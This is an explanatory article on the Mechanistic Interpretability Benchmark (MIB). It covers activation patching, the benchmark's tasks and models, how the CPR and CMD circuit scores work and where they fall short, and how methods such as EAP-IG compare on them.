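# The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB): its circuit and causal variable tracks

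## What MIB tests, and on which models and tasks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is a set of tasks, models and scoring rules for comparing methods that explain how language models work. Mechanistic interpretability looks for these explanations in a model's components and computations. Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and 20 colleagues released the benchmark in April 2025 in the paper *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* and presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The team came from Northeastern University, the Technion, the Pr(Ai)²R Group and about eight other institutions.

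Mueller and colleagues built MIB because the field had many methods and no common way to rank them. Researchers who proposed a new method would typically test it on one or two tasks, using a measure they chose themselves, so readers could not tell whether the method was better or had just been tested on tasks that suited it. Mueller and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks compared methods within a single class or on particular tasks and models. They describe any benchmark as a claim about what a field should care about. MIB's claim is that a good method should locate the mechanism behind a task, or the place of a concept, precisely enough for an experiment on the model to confirm it. MIB cannot evaluate a method that describes a component persuasively but does not identify a location where researchers can intervene.

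### The parts of a transformer

All of MIB's models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, its hidden vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

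Attention heads and MLP blocks add to the vector at each position. An attention head assigns a weight to the current position in the text and to every earlier one, takes a weighted mix of information from them, and adds it to the vector at the current position. Only attention heads move information between positions, and each layer has several. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feedforward block, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size.

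After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. If we leave normalization aside, the whole model comes down to

logits = (input vector + sum of all attention head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) × output matrix.

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the logits. If the logit for "John" is 3 higher than the logit for "Nick", the model gives "John" about 20 times the probability of "Nick" (e³ ≈ 20).

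Because the components' outputs are added together, we can describe what a single attention head or MLP block contributes. MIB treats each of them as a node. An edge connects one node's output to a later node's input. Each component takes the sum of all earlier outputs as its input, so GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks but, by the usual count, more than 30,000 edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges proposed to perform a given task.

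In MIB, a "neuron" is any single dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not a non-linearity precedes it. Ferrando and colleagues follow a common, narrower usage, in which a neuron is a value that comes straight out of the non-linear function inside an MLP block. They explain that this function acts on each number separately, which gives individual dimensions some reason to line up with meaningful properties. This reason doesn't apply to dimensions of the residual stream. So when MIB's headline finding says that the features of sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break a hidden vector into more interpretable pieces) did no better than neurons, it is comparing them with neurons that there was little theoretical reason to expect to do well.

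### Activation patching and the counterfactual input

Both tracks of the benchmark use activation patching, which means replacing a component's activation with the value it takes on another input and observing the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among its other names.

One MIB prompt is "After Nick and John spent some time at the car dealership ...". The expected next word is "John", since Nick is the one offering. Changing the second "Nick" to "Bob" gives the counterfactual input, in which no name occurs twice and nothing favours John over Nick as the recipient.

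To test a particular attention head, a researcher runs the model on the Bob prompt and saves the head's output, then runs the original prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. All later layers work on the altered sum. The researcher then compares the logits of "John" and "Nick" with those from an undisturbed run on the original prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, describes this as three runs on two prompts. If John's lead over Nick shrinks, the head was carrying something that depends on whether the second name is Nick or Bob. If the lead holds, the head may play no part in the choice, or another component may be making up for the loss. To test an edge, the researcher sends the swapped value to only one later component and the original value to the rest.

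Patching in activations from a second prompt is more selective than setting a head's output to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on it hold many facts at once, including that the sentence is in English, that it is about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component disturbs all of them. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence disturbs only what depends on the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" disturbs only what depends on the landmark.

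The drawback of this precision is that the counterfactual partly defines the task, because patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list counterfactual options for sentences like the Nick-and-John one, and the table below adapts their list to use MIB's names.

| Names in the counterfactual (original: Nick and John … Nick) | What patching then traces |
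|---|---|
| Nick and John … John | Who receives, both the name and its place in the sentence |
| John and Nick … John | The recipient's name, but not its place, which stays second |
| Nick and John … Bob | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Three unrelated names | All the components involved |

With the Bob prompt, the opening "Nick and John" is the same in both runs. A component that only carries those two names forward has the same activation in each, so patching it changes nothing, and a circuit can leave it out without losing score. Under a counterfactual with three new names, leaving out the same component could lower the score severely. Two researchers using different counterfactuals could therefore report different circuits for the same task and both be right. MIB supplies counterfactuals for the training, validation and test examples and fixes the pairing, according to *Findings of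 the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a workshop competition run on the benchmark. This makes methods comparable, though other contrasts could also be sensible, and Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results are not evidence about behaviour on prompts other than those used.

The direction of the swap also affects the result. Patching counterfactual activations into the original run shows what breaks, while patching original activations into the counterfactual run shows what is restored. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, breaking one has no visible effect because the other still works, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, breaking either one spoils the answer, and restoring only one does nothing. To score a circuit, MIB patches counterfactual activations into everything outside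 it at once, and the score depends on how much of the model's original preference remains.

### The tasks

Four tasks appear in both tracks of the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues chose two because interpretability researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not.

In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence mentions two people, such as Nick and John, one of whom gives something away, and the model must name the other. It is among the most studied tasks in the field, in part because even small models do it well. Every name in MIB's version is a single token for all of the models, so the whole answer is in one set of logits. In arithmetic, the other familiar task, the model adds or subtracts numbers with up to two digits, in prompts such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?"

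The two less familiar tasks are both multiple choice. MCQA (multiple-choice question answering) is synthetic and deliberately easy. A typical prompt states that a box is brown, then asks what colour it is and offers gray, black, white and brown under the letters A to D. Since the prompt contains the answer, the model only has to match it to the right letter. The other task uses grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). One question asks whether dry, wet, oily or lotion-covered palms will produce the most heat when a boy rubs his hands together. ARC has the same four-choice format as MCQA but also requires knowledge that is not in the prompt. MIB keeps ARC's Easy and Challenge parts separate because models do much worse on Challenge.

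The mix of tasks is sensible. The familiar tasks let the team check the benchmark against earlier findings, which they report it reproduces. But a method developed on IOI may do well there only because it suits that task, and the multiple-choice tasks offer some protection against this.

A fifth task, RAVEL, appears only in the causal variable track. The model has to give a city's country, continent or language by completing prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of". The task tests whether a method can separate one attribute from the others, so that changing a city's continent inside the model doesn't also change its language.

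### The models, and why some pairs are missing

MIB uses five models. Four are ordinary language models from different developers: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (about 0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (about 2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (about 8 billion). The fifth is a small transformer from the InterpBench collection, which its makers trained to contain a known circuit so that proposed circuits can be checked against it.

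MIB does not test every model on every task. Looking for the mechanism behind an ability that a model lacks has little point, so Mueller and colleagues first measured each model's accuracy and concentrated on model-task pairs where it reached at least 75%. GPT-2 Small gets 6% on MCQA, while picking one of the four letters at random would give 25%, so it is mostly failing to give a sensible answer rather than choosing the wrong letter. The circuit track also leaves out Gemma and Qwen on arithmetic because they split numbers into separate digits, so a two-digit answer is not a single next token.

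| Task | Training examples | Validation examples | Test examples (public / private) | Ordinary models in the circuit half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | All four |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 / 1,000 | Llama-3.1 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 / 1,000 | Llama-3.1 |
| MCQA | 110 | 50 | 50 / 50 | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 / 1,188 | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
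| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 / 586 | Llama-3.1 |
| RAVEL | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | None |

The last column adds up to twelve model-task pairs, and later work still uses the same twelve. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which introduces a new circuit-finding method, describes them as covering four models and six tasks. Llama-3.1 appears in every row that lists a model, but GPT-2 Small appears only in the IOI row, so IOI is the only task on which all four models can be compared.

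### Data splits and leaderboards

Researchers use the training examples to find circuits or train their methods, the validation examples to adjust settings, and the public test set for quick checks. Anyone can download all three for free from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The organisers do not release the private test set. In IOI, it contains names and objects that occur in neither the public training set nor the public test set, so a method that relies on particular names will do worse on it.

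Small differences between methods on MCQA are not very reliable because each question in a 50-question test set changes accuracy by two percentage points.

To get a score on the private set, researchers must submit their results to the organisers, who run the evaluation. The project's Hugging Face account, mib-bench, hosts two public leaderboards, one for each half of the benchmark. A circuit entry contains either an importance score for every node or edge, or nine ready-made circuits of prescribed sizes. A concept entry contains code that transforms a hidden vector and the token positions at which to apply it. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the call for entries to the workshop competition, allowed two submissions a week, which limits how much researchers can tune a method against the hidden data by trial and error. The leaderboards stayed open after the competition ended. Researchers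 can also use the public test set without submitting to a leaderboard, as the *Slaying the Hydra* team did.

### The two tracks

MIB has two tracks, circuit localization and causal variable localization. In their lay summary for ICML, Mueller and colleagues say that the first checks whether a method can find all the components that matter for a task, regardless of what they do, and the second whether it can find where the model computes a given concept. For the sum 17 + 25, an entry in the circuit track picks out the attention heads, MLP blocks and edges that together get the model to "42". It can score very well even if nobody knows what any of those heads do. An entry in the causal variable track starts from a hypothesis about how the model might add, such as that it carries a 1 from the units to the tens, and has to find the part of a hidden vector that holds the carried 1. If it has found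 the right part, patching in the value from a sum with no carry should change the model's answer to 32.

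## How a circuit is scored, and what the scores miss

A circuit-finding method assigns each edge in a model a number for its importance to the task. MIB turns these numbers into a score in five steps.

1. Rank the edges and keep the top share, k, as the circuit. MIB does this at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.
2. Patch everything outside the circuit with activations from the counterfactual input.
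3. Measure m, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's answer.
4. Convert m into faithfulness, f, by comparing the circuit with the full model and with an empty circuit.
5. Plot f against k, join the ten points with straight lines, and measure the area.

The formula for step 4 is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

Patching every component gives the empty circuit, which behaves like the full model run on the counterfactual prompt. Suppose the original problem is 27 + 64 and the counterfactual problem is 42 + 29. Then m is the logit of "91" minus the logit of "71". If m is 8 for the full model and −8 for the empty circuit, a circuit with m = 4 has a faithfulness of (4 − (−8)) / (8 − (−8)) = 12/16, or 0.75. A circuit that gives the two answers equal logits would still score 0.5.

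Mueller and colleagues use ten sizes because the quality of a single circuit depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off. Averaging over sizes lets them compare methods instead of individual circuits. A method does better if it reaches high faithfulness with few edges.

### Two scores from one curve

MIB takes two areas from the faithfulness curve:

- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(k) dk, the area under the curve. Higher is better.
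- CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best.

Earlier papers used "faithfulness" for two aims, and some mixed them. One is to find the components that help the model do the task, and the other is to find every component that affects performance, including those that hurt it. GPT-2 Small's best-known IOI circuit contains "negative name mover" heads, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. Leaving them out can make the circuit better at the task, which raises CPR, but less like the model, which worsens CMD. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid. They suggest CPR for studying what promotes a behaviour and CMD for explaining the model's whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

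Both scores need a common unit of size, because some methods rank whole nodes and others rank edges or neurons. MIB uses a weighted edge count:

size = sum, over the circuit's edges, of (neurons kept in the source node ÷ all neurons in the source node).

Keeping a whole node therefore counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping 96 of the 768 dimensions of its output counts as keeping an eighth of each edge. k is the total divided by the number of edges in the model.

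Because circuit size is counted in edges, a single whole node can exceed the limit. An attention head in GPT-2 Small's first layer feeds about 400 later inputs, which is more edges than any of the four smallest circuits may contain. Mueller and colleagues therefore ran their node-based methods on individual neurons, since otherwise several of the circuits would have been empty.

### Why large circuits dominate

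MIB also scores random rankings as a control. A random half of a model's edges can almost never do the task, so f stays near 0 until k = 0.5 and then climbs to 1 at k = 1, where the circuit is the whole model. The region under that curve is a triangle with area ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so a random ranking should have a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. The published random scores range from 0.25 to 0.32 for CPR and from 0.68 to 0.75 for CMD.

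The triangle covers half the horizontal axis but depends on only two of the ten circuits. Applying the trapezoidal rule to all ten sizes gives each one's weight in the score.

| Circuit size (k) | Approximate edges in GPT-2 Small | Weight in CPR and CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 0.05% |
| 0.2% | 65 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 160 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 325 | 0.75% |
| 2% | 650 | 2% |
| 5% | 1,600 | 4% |
| 10% | 3,200 | 7.5% |
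| 20% | 6,500 | 20% |
| 50% | 16,200 | 40% |
| 100% | 32,500 | 25% |

The five smallest circuits, the only ones a person could hope to read through, make up 3.4% of the score. Suppose one method reaches perfect faithfulness at 1% of the edges and another at 10%, and each has zero faithfulness at smaller sizes. Their CPRs would be 0.99 and 0.93. The second method could make up the difference by reaching a faithfulness of 1.2 at the 50% size.

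### Overshoot

Faithfulness above 1, called overshoot, means that the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by more in the circuit than in the full model. Faithfulness can exceed 1 by any amount because logit differences have no upper bound.

For any one set of circuits, CPR − 1 cannot exceed CMD, because CPR − 1 is the area under f − 1 and CMD is the area under |1 − f|, which is never smaller. If f never overshoots 1, the two scores add up to 1, as they do for random rankings.

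MIB's published results seem to break this rule because, as *MIB* explains in an appendix, the CPR and CMD it reports for a method come from different circuits. On IOI with Gemma-2, for example, EAP-IG-inputs, a fast method for estimating what patching each edge would do, has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04, although circuits with a CPR of 3.20 must have a CMD of at least 2.20. For CPR, MIB keeps the edges with the highest scores, so edges that work against the right answer come last. For CMD, it keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. This is reasonable given the two aims, but it means that good values for both in a method's row don't show that the method found a circuit that is good in both ways.

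Mueller and colleagues write that they could not bound the scores without losing information, since nobody knows the best and worst possible values for a real model. Their leaderboard includes a column that passes each score through a sigmoid function before averaging, so that no single task dominates. This turns a CPR of 1 into 0.73 and a CPR of 3.2 into 0.96, so overshoot still raises a circuit's score, but by less.

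### Scores that favour small circuits

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) object that CPR can let large overshoot at some circuit sizes cancel out poor faithfulness at others, and that measuring area on a linear scale makes the score depend mostly on large circuits. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because their own method leads MIB's leaderboard on CPR.

Their alternative, compactness, changes both things. At each size, they count the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the counterfactual's answer. They then average this share over the logarithm of circuit size:

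compactness = ∫ (share of prompts right) d(log k) ÷ (log k_max − log k_min).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and overshoot gets no credit. The size ranges from 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100% would each count for a third of the result on MIB's range of sizes. In CPR, these ranges count for about 1%, 9% and 90%.

Compactness loses some information. In the addition example, a circuit that moves m from −8 to −1 has recovered much of the computation, but it gets no credit because it still scores the wrong answer higher. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that logit differences can pick up partial effects like this one. Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference because earlier activation patching experiments had supported it, though they concede that no choice is perfect.

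The circuit recognition score (CRS) from *Slaying the Hydra* is a compromise that keeps the logit difference, caps faithfulness at 1, and averages on a logarithmic scale. In the paper's example, subject-verb agreement on Qwen3-1.7B, one method's circuits recover the behaviour from the smallest sizes onward, while another's stay at zero faithfulness until they include about 1% of the components and then overshoot.

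| Score | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

CRS is more useful here for someone who wants a small circuit to study. But because of the cap, a circuit with a faithfulness of 3 scores the same as one that matches the model exactly, so CRS cannot replace CMD as a check on overshoot.

### Whether the model needs the circuit

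Faithfulness tests whether a circuit can do the task when everything else is patched, not whether the full model depends on that circuit. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that take over the IOI task when the usual heads stop working, so removing a faithful circuit may reduce its performance on the task only slightly.

*Slaying the Hydra* measures this with a score called "kill", which is the performance lost when only the circuit is patched, divided by the performance lost when all the candidate components are patched. A kill of 1 means that patching the circuit does as much damage as patching all the candidates.

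Kill equals 1 minus the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues considered using it to measure completeness, meaning whether a circuit contains every component that matters. They decided against it because performance is easy to damage, even without removing the full circuit. For example, *Slaying the Hydra* reports that patching the first layer's MLP block in GPT-2 Small destroys performance on every task tested. A "circuit" containing only that block would have an excellent kill score but explain nothing about IOI.

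Their second score, "net", deals with this problem by subtracting the damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average of max(0, kill on each other task).

Removing the first MLP block would give a net score near zero. Net is the better measure if the aim is to switch off one behaviour and leave the rest intact, though the score depends on which other tasks the researcher includes. The team's own method and Arora and colleagues' method each do better on the measure closest to their training. The team's method trains by patching the circuit, the effect of which kill measures, while Arora and colleagues' method trains by patching everything else, the effect of which faithfulness measures.

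### Whether circuits reproduce errors

A circuit that explains a model should also make the same mistakes as the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* by separating the prompts that a model answers correctly from those it doesn't. For each group, they counted how often the circuit picked the same answer as the model.

GPT-2 Small fails on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts, so its errors barely affect a score averaged over all prompts. In tests that replaced activations outside the circuit with averages, four circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. One of the four, which researchers had worked out by hand, had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced 15.2% of the errors. The gap was smaller with counterfactual patching, which is closer to what MIB does. The circuits then reproduced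 91% to 98% of correct answers and 18% to 51% of errors.

Zhang and colleagues also used MIB's data in six settings. On ARC Challenge with Gemma-2, the circuits had a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.05, which looks nearly perfect. Yet the circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and 54.4% of the errors. The rarity of errors cannot explain this gap, since 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. (MIB's own twelve pairs do not include this one.)

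Part of the gap exists because models tend to make errors when two answers are close, and a small disturbance can then change the model's choice. When the team compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, several of the gaps on MIB's tasks narrowed. On ARC Challenge with Llama-3.1, the gap reversed for circuits with 2% of the edges, with 46.7% agreement on correct answers and 54.9% on errors. On ARC Easy with Gemma-2, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained for circuits with 5%, 10% and 20% of the edges.

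On IOI, the team showed that the hand-made circuit was missing real parts of the computation. After they restored 63 omitted combinations of attention head and text position, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Biasing the circuit towards the wrong name, with the same loss of agreement on correct answers, reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. Mueller and colleagues offer CMD as the score for a model's full algorithm, but a circuit can closely match the model's average logit difference without reproducing most of its individual errors. Reporting agreement on errors next to CMD would be an easy improvement.

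### Nodes, edges and rival circuits

Many circuit studies keep all the outgoing edges of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this source-level evaluation and compare it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges in the circuit. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Source-level evaluation raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

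MIB largely avoids this problem. It patches the edges that an edge circuit leaves out, and when a method includes a whole node, the weighted edge count counts all of that node's outgoing edges. The finding is more a reason not to compare MIB's scores with those of older, node-based studies.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also extracted circuits separately for rare and common tokens, more than once for each group. In the largest model, two circuits for the same group of tokens shared only about 38% of their combined edges. But edges that appeared only in one group's circuits improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. Quite different circuits can therefore perform the same task. MIB was designed to compare methods by whether they find circuits that work, and a high CPR or a low CMD shows that a method does. Neither score can establish that a circuit is the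 only one that works.

### The one model with a known circuit

Only the small InterpBench-style transformer allows a direct check of the edges. It has six layers of four heads each, and Mueller and colleagues trained it to do IOI using a simplified circuit. They score a method on it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect score is 1, and guessing should give 0.5. AUROC also measures completeness, because a method loses points for every true edge it ranks too low. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automated measure of completeness for the other four models.

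| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 |
| EAP with counterfactual activations | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Exact edge patching, in the last row, surprisingly does worse than a random ranking here, although it has the highest CPR of any method on IOI with GPT-2 Small. It measures the effect of each edge by patching it, while the EAP methods only estimate that effect. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. They ran the method on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are patched together. The first reason seems weak by itself, since too little data should push a ranking towards 0.5, not far below it. The second is more plausible, but the EAP methods also treat edges separately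 and do much better.

Some researchers doubt that a benchmark can settle such questions. In one forum discussion, a researcher argued that interpretability has no equivalent of test-set accuracy to expose bad ideas, so researchers must design their own checks against fooling themselves. The researcher was warning against habits borrowed from mainstream machine learning and did not mention MIB. When a commenter brought up InterpBench, the researcher welcomed models with known circuits but replied that we don't know what algorithm a normally trained model has learned, and that a model forced to use a particular algorithm may not resemble a normal one.

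MIB can expose a method whose circuits do no better than random ones or fail on new prompts, so the argument goes too far if it means that no benchmark catches mistakes. But the dilemma describes MIB's models well, since four have no known circuit and the fifth is a tiny model with a circuit trained into it. Exact edge patching's score of 0.28 could come from a fault in the method or from a peculiarity of that tiny model, and MIB has no second known circuit on which to check.

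## Which circuit-finding methods score best

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested in 2025. By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution, which learns its ranking through training, had a far higher CPR, but most of its lead came from overshoot.

### How the methods work

Exact edge patching measures how much m, the right answer's lead, falls when the researcher patches each edge in turn. This takes one run per edge, so GPT-2 Small needs more than 30,000 runs for each pair of prompts. Among the ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues had enough compute to run it only on GPT-2 Small and Qwen.

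Attribution patching avoids these runs by using the gradient of m, which is the rate at which m changes when an activation changes slightly:

estimated loss of m = (original activation − counterfactual activation) × gradient of m.

The edge version, EAP, uses the sending node's output as the activation and takes the gradient at the receiving node's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every edge.

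The estimate assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the counterfactual. Suppose that m = 10 × sigmoid(a) and that patching moves a from 5 to −5. Patching then lowers m by 9.87. But the curve is almost flat at a = 5, with a gradient of 0.066, so the estimate for this 10-unit change in a is only 10 × 0.066 = 0.66.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. MIB uses five points, which in the example are a = −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. The gradient at these points averages 0.98, so the estimate rises to 9.8.

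EAP-IG-inputs blends the token vectors of the two prompts and runs the whole model on each blend. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model one layer at a time, so the number of passes it needs also grows with the number of layers. On GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, it needs about 60 passes, compared with 5 for EAP-IG-inputs.

Mask-learning methods give each edge a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its original signal gets through. Training adjusts these values, setting as many of them as possible to 0 while keeping the model's output the same. MIB's example is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which needed too much memory to run on Gemma and Llama.

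Information flow routes (IFR) is a method that uses no interventions or counterfactuals. It keeps an edge if the sending node's output is very similar to the receiving node's input, on the assumption that this similarity is a sign that the sender wrote to the receiver.

### The 2025 results

Each cell below gives CMD, then CPR. The CMD scores come from *MIB*. The CPR scores come from Arad and colleagues' report on the BlackboxNLP competition, which reprinted the baselines. NAP-IG is the node version of attribution patching with integrated gradients.

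| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen | ARC Easy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 | Too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.11 / 0.80 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.11 / 1.04 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
| NAP-IG | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.26 |

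Across all the published model-task pairs, with addition and subtraction merged, average CPR is 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, 1.30 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.93 for plain EAP. Their average CMDs are much closer, at 0.07, 0.09 and 0.08 in the same order. Integrated gradients help a lot in finding the components that push the model towards the right answer, but plain EAP, which takes the least compute, is almost as good on CMD.

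UGS matches the best methods on IOI, with a CMD of 0.03 on both models it could run on, but its CMD is a worse 0.20 on MCQA with Qwen. IFR usually beats random rankings but does worse than them in three cases, including IOI with Llama (0.83 for IFR against 0.74 for random).

Exact edge patching scores best on IOI with GPT-2 Small but poorly with Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because it used too few examples and scores edges one at a time, the same reasons they suggest for its poor result on the model with a known circuit. Scoring edges one at a time can mislead when, for example, backup heads hide the effect of patching the usual heads.

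*Slaying the Hydra* measured this on GPT-2 Small. The main name-copying heads scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74, although the main heads should score higher. With later components held at their original values so that they could not compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. But exact edge patching does best on GPT-2 Small, so backup heads cannot fully explain why it fails on Qwen.

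Another possible reason is that exact patching tests each edge in an otherwise undisturbed model, whereas MIB tests a circuit with everything else patched. The blended inputs in EAP-IG-inputs shift every component partway to its counterfactual value, which is closer to MIB's test. Still, testing components separately is not always worse than using gradients. In *Hydra*'s experiments on five tasks and three models, exact patching of whole attention heads had an average faithfulness score, measured with CRS, of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for EAP-IG.

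The direction of patching matters more. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora et al.) tested both directions on whole nodes. The average CPR was 1.15 when nodes were scored by how much patching each one hurt performance, but only 0.28, about the same as random, when they were scored by how much each one restored in the counterfactual run. Restoring one component has almost no effect if a task needs many at once.

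### Nodes, and the choice of replacement values

Node circuits do badly on CMD, where NAP-IG scores between 0.18 and 0.67. Mueller and colleagues think this is because including a node in a circuit means including all its outgoing edges. An edge circuit can keep a head's one useful edge and drop hundreds of others, so it can perform the same computation at a smaller size.

Node methods sometimes have the highest CPR. NAP-IG scores highest of the 2025 baselines on MCQA with Llama, at 1.87 against 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs. Some of NAP-IG's poor results may come from using only five integration steps. In *Matryoshka*'s tests of whole nodes on MIB's validation data, raising the number of steps from five to ten increased the average CPR from 0.82 to 1.30, and raising it to 30 made no further difference. For edges, going from five to ten steps increased the average only from 1.56 to 1.61.

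Methods also score better when they find circuits with the same kind of patching that MIB uses to evaluate them. On IOI with GPT-2 Small, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with average activations, and 0.30 with "optimal" replacement values, which are trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible.

Mueller and colleagues expected this. The counterfactual version resembles the test more closely, and it isolates the exact difference between the two prompts. But on the small model with a known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on patching, average activations do slightly better than counterfactual ones (0.78 against 0.73). This suggests part of the advantage comes from resembling the test, though a single small model is weak evidence.

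### The BlackboxNLP competition

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task was the first community test of the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and all three built on existing ideas.

Mondorf's team combined methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. Their sequential ensemble starts from EAP-IG-inputs scores and refines them with edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask. Their hybrid averages the sequential ensemble's scores with the other three sets, and it did best. On IOI, it raised CPR from EAP-IG-inputs' 1.85 to 2.43 on GPT-2 Small and from 1.63 to 1.88 on Qwen. On MCQA with Qwen, it cut CMD from 0.08 to 0.04. The team entered results for only these three model-task pairs, so the competition doesn't show whether the gains extend to larger models.

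Nikankin's team kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they chose edges from them. They had noticed that some edges help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another, so they recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores had an unstable sign. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges with positive scores and filled the rest with the edges whose scores had the largest absolute values. They used integer linear programming to choose all the edges together instead of adding them greedily.

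The new method beat EAP-IG-inputs on CPR in seven of the nine columns that Arad and colleagues entered. On CMD, where lower is better, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other in eight columns, but the new method did much worse on MCQA with Llama, scoring 0.45 against 0.14. Its CPR for that task and model was better than that of EAP-IG-inputs, at 1.22 against 1.05. Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping unstable edges acts as a form of regularization, but that doesn't explain the poor CMD score.

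Brunello's team scored whole paths from the input to the output. Patching an edge disturbs every path that contains it, so the team's method changes the signals between nodes in a way that affects only one path. On IOI, it did well with GPT-2 Small (CMD 0.02, CPR 2.24) but much worse with Qwen (CMD 0.57, CPR 0.35). Exact edge patching shows the same sharp decline, so good results on the field's most familiar model and task don't reliably predict good results elsewhere.

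Small score differences in this competition deserve little weight. Arad and colleagues label all their scores as private-test results, but their baseline CMDs are identical to those in *MIB*'s main results, which appear to come from the public test set. If so, the entries and baselines were scored on different examples, with different names in the IOI task. That could easily produce a gap of 0.01 or 0.02, but the failures on Llama and Qwen are too large to explain this way.

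### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) changes how the gradient is calculated. It runs the model normally, then holds constant the normalization factors, the attention weights, and the gating effect of the MLPs' non-linear functions. This makes the model nearly linear, and in a linear model, multiplying a change by the gradient accurately estimates the change's effect. Where two signals multiply each other, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting their effect twice. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients need several.

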